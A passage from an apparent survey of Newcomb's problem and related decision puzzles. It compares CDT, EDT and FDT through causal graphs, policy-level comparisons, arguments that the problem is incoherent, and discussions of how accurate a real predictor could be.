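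The sign test does not extend easily to three options. In Gallow's Utility Cycle case, each pair of boxes has one that is better whichever of the two the agent expects to take. The instability appears only when all three boxes are available.

The test also doesn't explain what makes the hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and Bomb difficult, because the dispute in those cases is about whether to assess single choices or policies. It doesn't distinguish XOR Blackmail from Newcomb's problem either, although functional decision theory agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem and with CDT in XOR Blackmail.

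In the Irrational Man, taking only the left box has a lead of 90 if that choice is irrational, and a lead of −110 if taking both boxes is irrational. These leads resemble those in other unstable cases, but the "states" here are verdicts about what Adam should do.

### What causal graphs add

Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and Amelia's choice have different payoffs, but the same causal graph can represent how the decision and the prediction are connected in all three. MacDermott and colleagues add a node for the agent's *decision rule*, which determines how she chooses in each situation. Arrows run from the rule to her decision and, through the predictor's method, to the prediction.

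The decision theories use this graph differently. Under CDT, the agent imagines setting the decision directly, which cuts the arrow from the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. Under EDT, the agent treats the decision as evidence about the rule, and the rule as evidence about the prediction. Under FDT, the agent imagines changing the rule itself, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

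MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could find out the probabilities each theory needs. An agent using EDT could watch what similar people choose and what they receive. CDT would require an experiment that assigned choices to people at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. Updateless CDT would require one that assigned whole decision rules at random. Nobody knows what experiment would provide the probabilities for FDT. This is a serious gap in FDT, though MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT could probably substitute for it.

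The graph also helps show whether a puzzle is consistent. If the agent sees the prediction before she chooses, and the prediction depends on her choice, the arrows form a loop. MacDermott and colleagues generalize their repair of the transparent-box problem into the principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the decision rule, not on the decision.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the agent's decision theory a variable in the model. The question is how people would fare on average if a policy-maker, perhaps through education, got everyone to follow the same theory. Let x be the smaller sum in Newcomb's problem and z the larger. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor would be to forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. CDT then does better if:

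Δ < x ÷ z

With the usual sums, x ÷ z is 0.001. The predictor's accuracy alone does not determine Δ. A predictor who relied on age, sex and education might be quite accurate now, but would not notice if a new course changed everyone's decision theory, so Δ would be zero. A predictor who measured brain activity might notice the change, and Δ could be close to 1. Evidentialists are therefore wrong to infer from accuracy alone that teaching their theory would make people rich.

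This comparison is close to Greene's proposal to vary the theory and see how the prediction changes. A policy-maker can use it to decide what to teach, but a causal theorist can accept the result and still say that taking both boxes is rational once the predictor has filled them. Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, on which each agent should maximise her own expected payoff instead of a population average. It does at least as well as any other theory if everyone's beliefs are correct and a person's theory affects her payoff only through her act. But to have correct beliefs in this sense, she must know exactly what each act would bring her. The man in Damascus would have to know which city Death was in, which would remove the puzzle.

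### Whether these are real decisions

Some philosophers think Newcomb's problem describes a choice that nobody could face. John Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation has all the features people naturally take the puzzle to have. Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, calls the situation science fiction. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged those who use the problem against EDT to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the necessary credences.

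Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability to deal with Newcomb's problem, but by 2004 he no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) quotes Jeffrey's comparison of the problem to M. C. Escher's staircase, which climbs continuously and ends where it began. In *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006), Slezak calls this kind of position the "no box" view because it denies that either choice is right.

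Slezak starts from the claim that a common cause explains the prediction. A predictor who scans the agent's brain must do so before she decides, so she seems free to change her mind afterwards, but a reliable predictor would foresee that too. Slezak concludes that no ordinary causal account can fit the puzzle, and that the agent is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma against herself. He compares her position to the Liar paradox. If she chooses the opposite of what the predictor foresees, and the predictor foresees whatever she chooses, then she chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses.

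The comparison fits Newcomb's problem poorly, because the problem doesn't require the chooser to do the opposite of what the predictor foresaw. She can take both boxes, as he expected, and leave with $1,000, and her reason for taking both is the same whatever he predicted. Slezak's formula better describes Death in Damascus, where the man survives only if he does what Death didn't foresee. Even there, being undecided doesn't give the man contradictory beliefs. The argument about changing one's mind also doesn't count against an imperfect predictor, and the theories already disagree when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time.

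Slezak also suggests simulating the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person becomes aware of deciding to act, so a computer could fill the box in that interval. Neal thinks such a short gap is ridiculous and that people need plenty of time to think after the prediction, because thinking beforehand might influence it.

### How good a predictor could be

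Neal answers Bermúdez's challenge with a predictor who needs only statistics. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each group, he is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can be equally accurate for both, at about 77%, by predicting that everyone in the smaller group and a random 14% of the larger group will take one box.

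To learn these proportions, he would first have to deceive people into thinking they faced an accurate predictor and see what they did. He might then have to repeat this, advertising a lower accuracy each time, until the advertised figure was true. Neal accepts that this would be expensive and unethical but thinks it possible.

The participants must also not know too much. If a woman knows her group and how the predictor treats it, she can work out before choosing how likely he is to have left her the million, and her choice gives her no further evidence. Neal finds this mistake in a published story in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only what she studies. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can infer that he has not left her the million.

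An experiment from 1992 offers some support for prediction by categories. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice of boxes from their answers to earlier questions. They also told them that 92% of those who took one box had found the larger prize, against 17% of those who took both. Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that, applied to the earlier answers, would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people. The prizes were also worth only about a dollar.

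An accuracy of 77% would also be enough for Amelia's godfather and for Death in the uneven version, though Neal's doubts about predicting people who waver may apply to the man in Damascus.

Showing that the problem is possible does not settle what to do in it. Neal thinks a realistic setting makes two-boxing obviously right. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in diet, religion, reading and bowling scores, any of which might help a predictor. A participant who knew exactly how these facts connected her choice to the forecast should take both boxes, and Neal infers that she should do the same if she doesn't know. Ahmed rejects this inference. He thinks learning the explanation gives her a different problem, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box only before she learns it.

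Neal also describes an impersonal version, in which the predictor estimates what most people in a population would do and fills either everyone's opaque box or no one's. Someone who thinks she is typical can still treat her choice as evidence of what the majority would do, so EDT recommends one box. But because everyone's opaque box has the same contents, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and one-boxers cannot argue that people who choose as they do end up richer.

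Near-perfect accuracy is another matter. A person's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether her pencil breaks, so Neal thinks that a predictor who was right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of her, and he suspects that an imperfect one would sometimes choose differently. (A program on a digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal treats that as a separate problem.)

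As in Newcomb Insurance, a participant who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. Suppose again that she gives this a credence of one half and cares about what the real participant wins. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is simulated, it causes the predictor to put a million in the real box. So:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

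CDT then agrees with EDT that she should take one box. This agreement depends on her caring about the real participant even if she is the simulation, and on the disputed view that anything that works like a mind has experiences. If she can be sure the simulation is not conscious, she knows she is the real participant, and taking both boxes is again better by $1,000 in every state.
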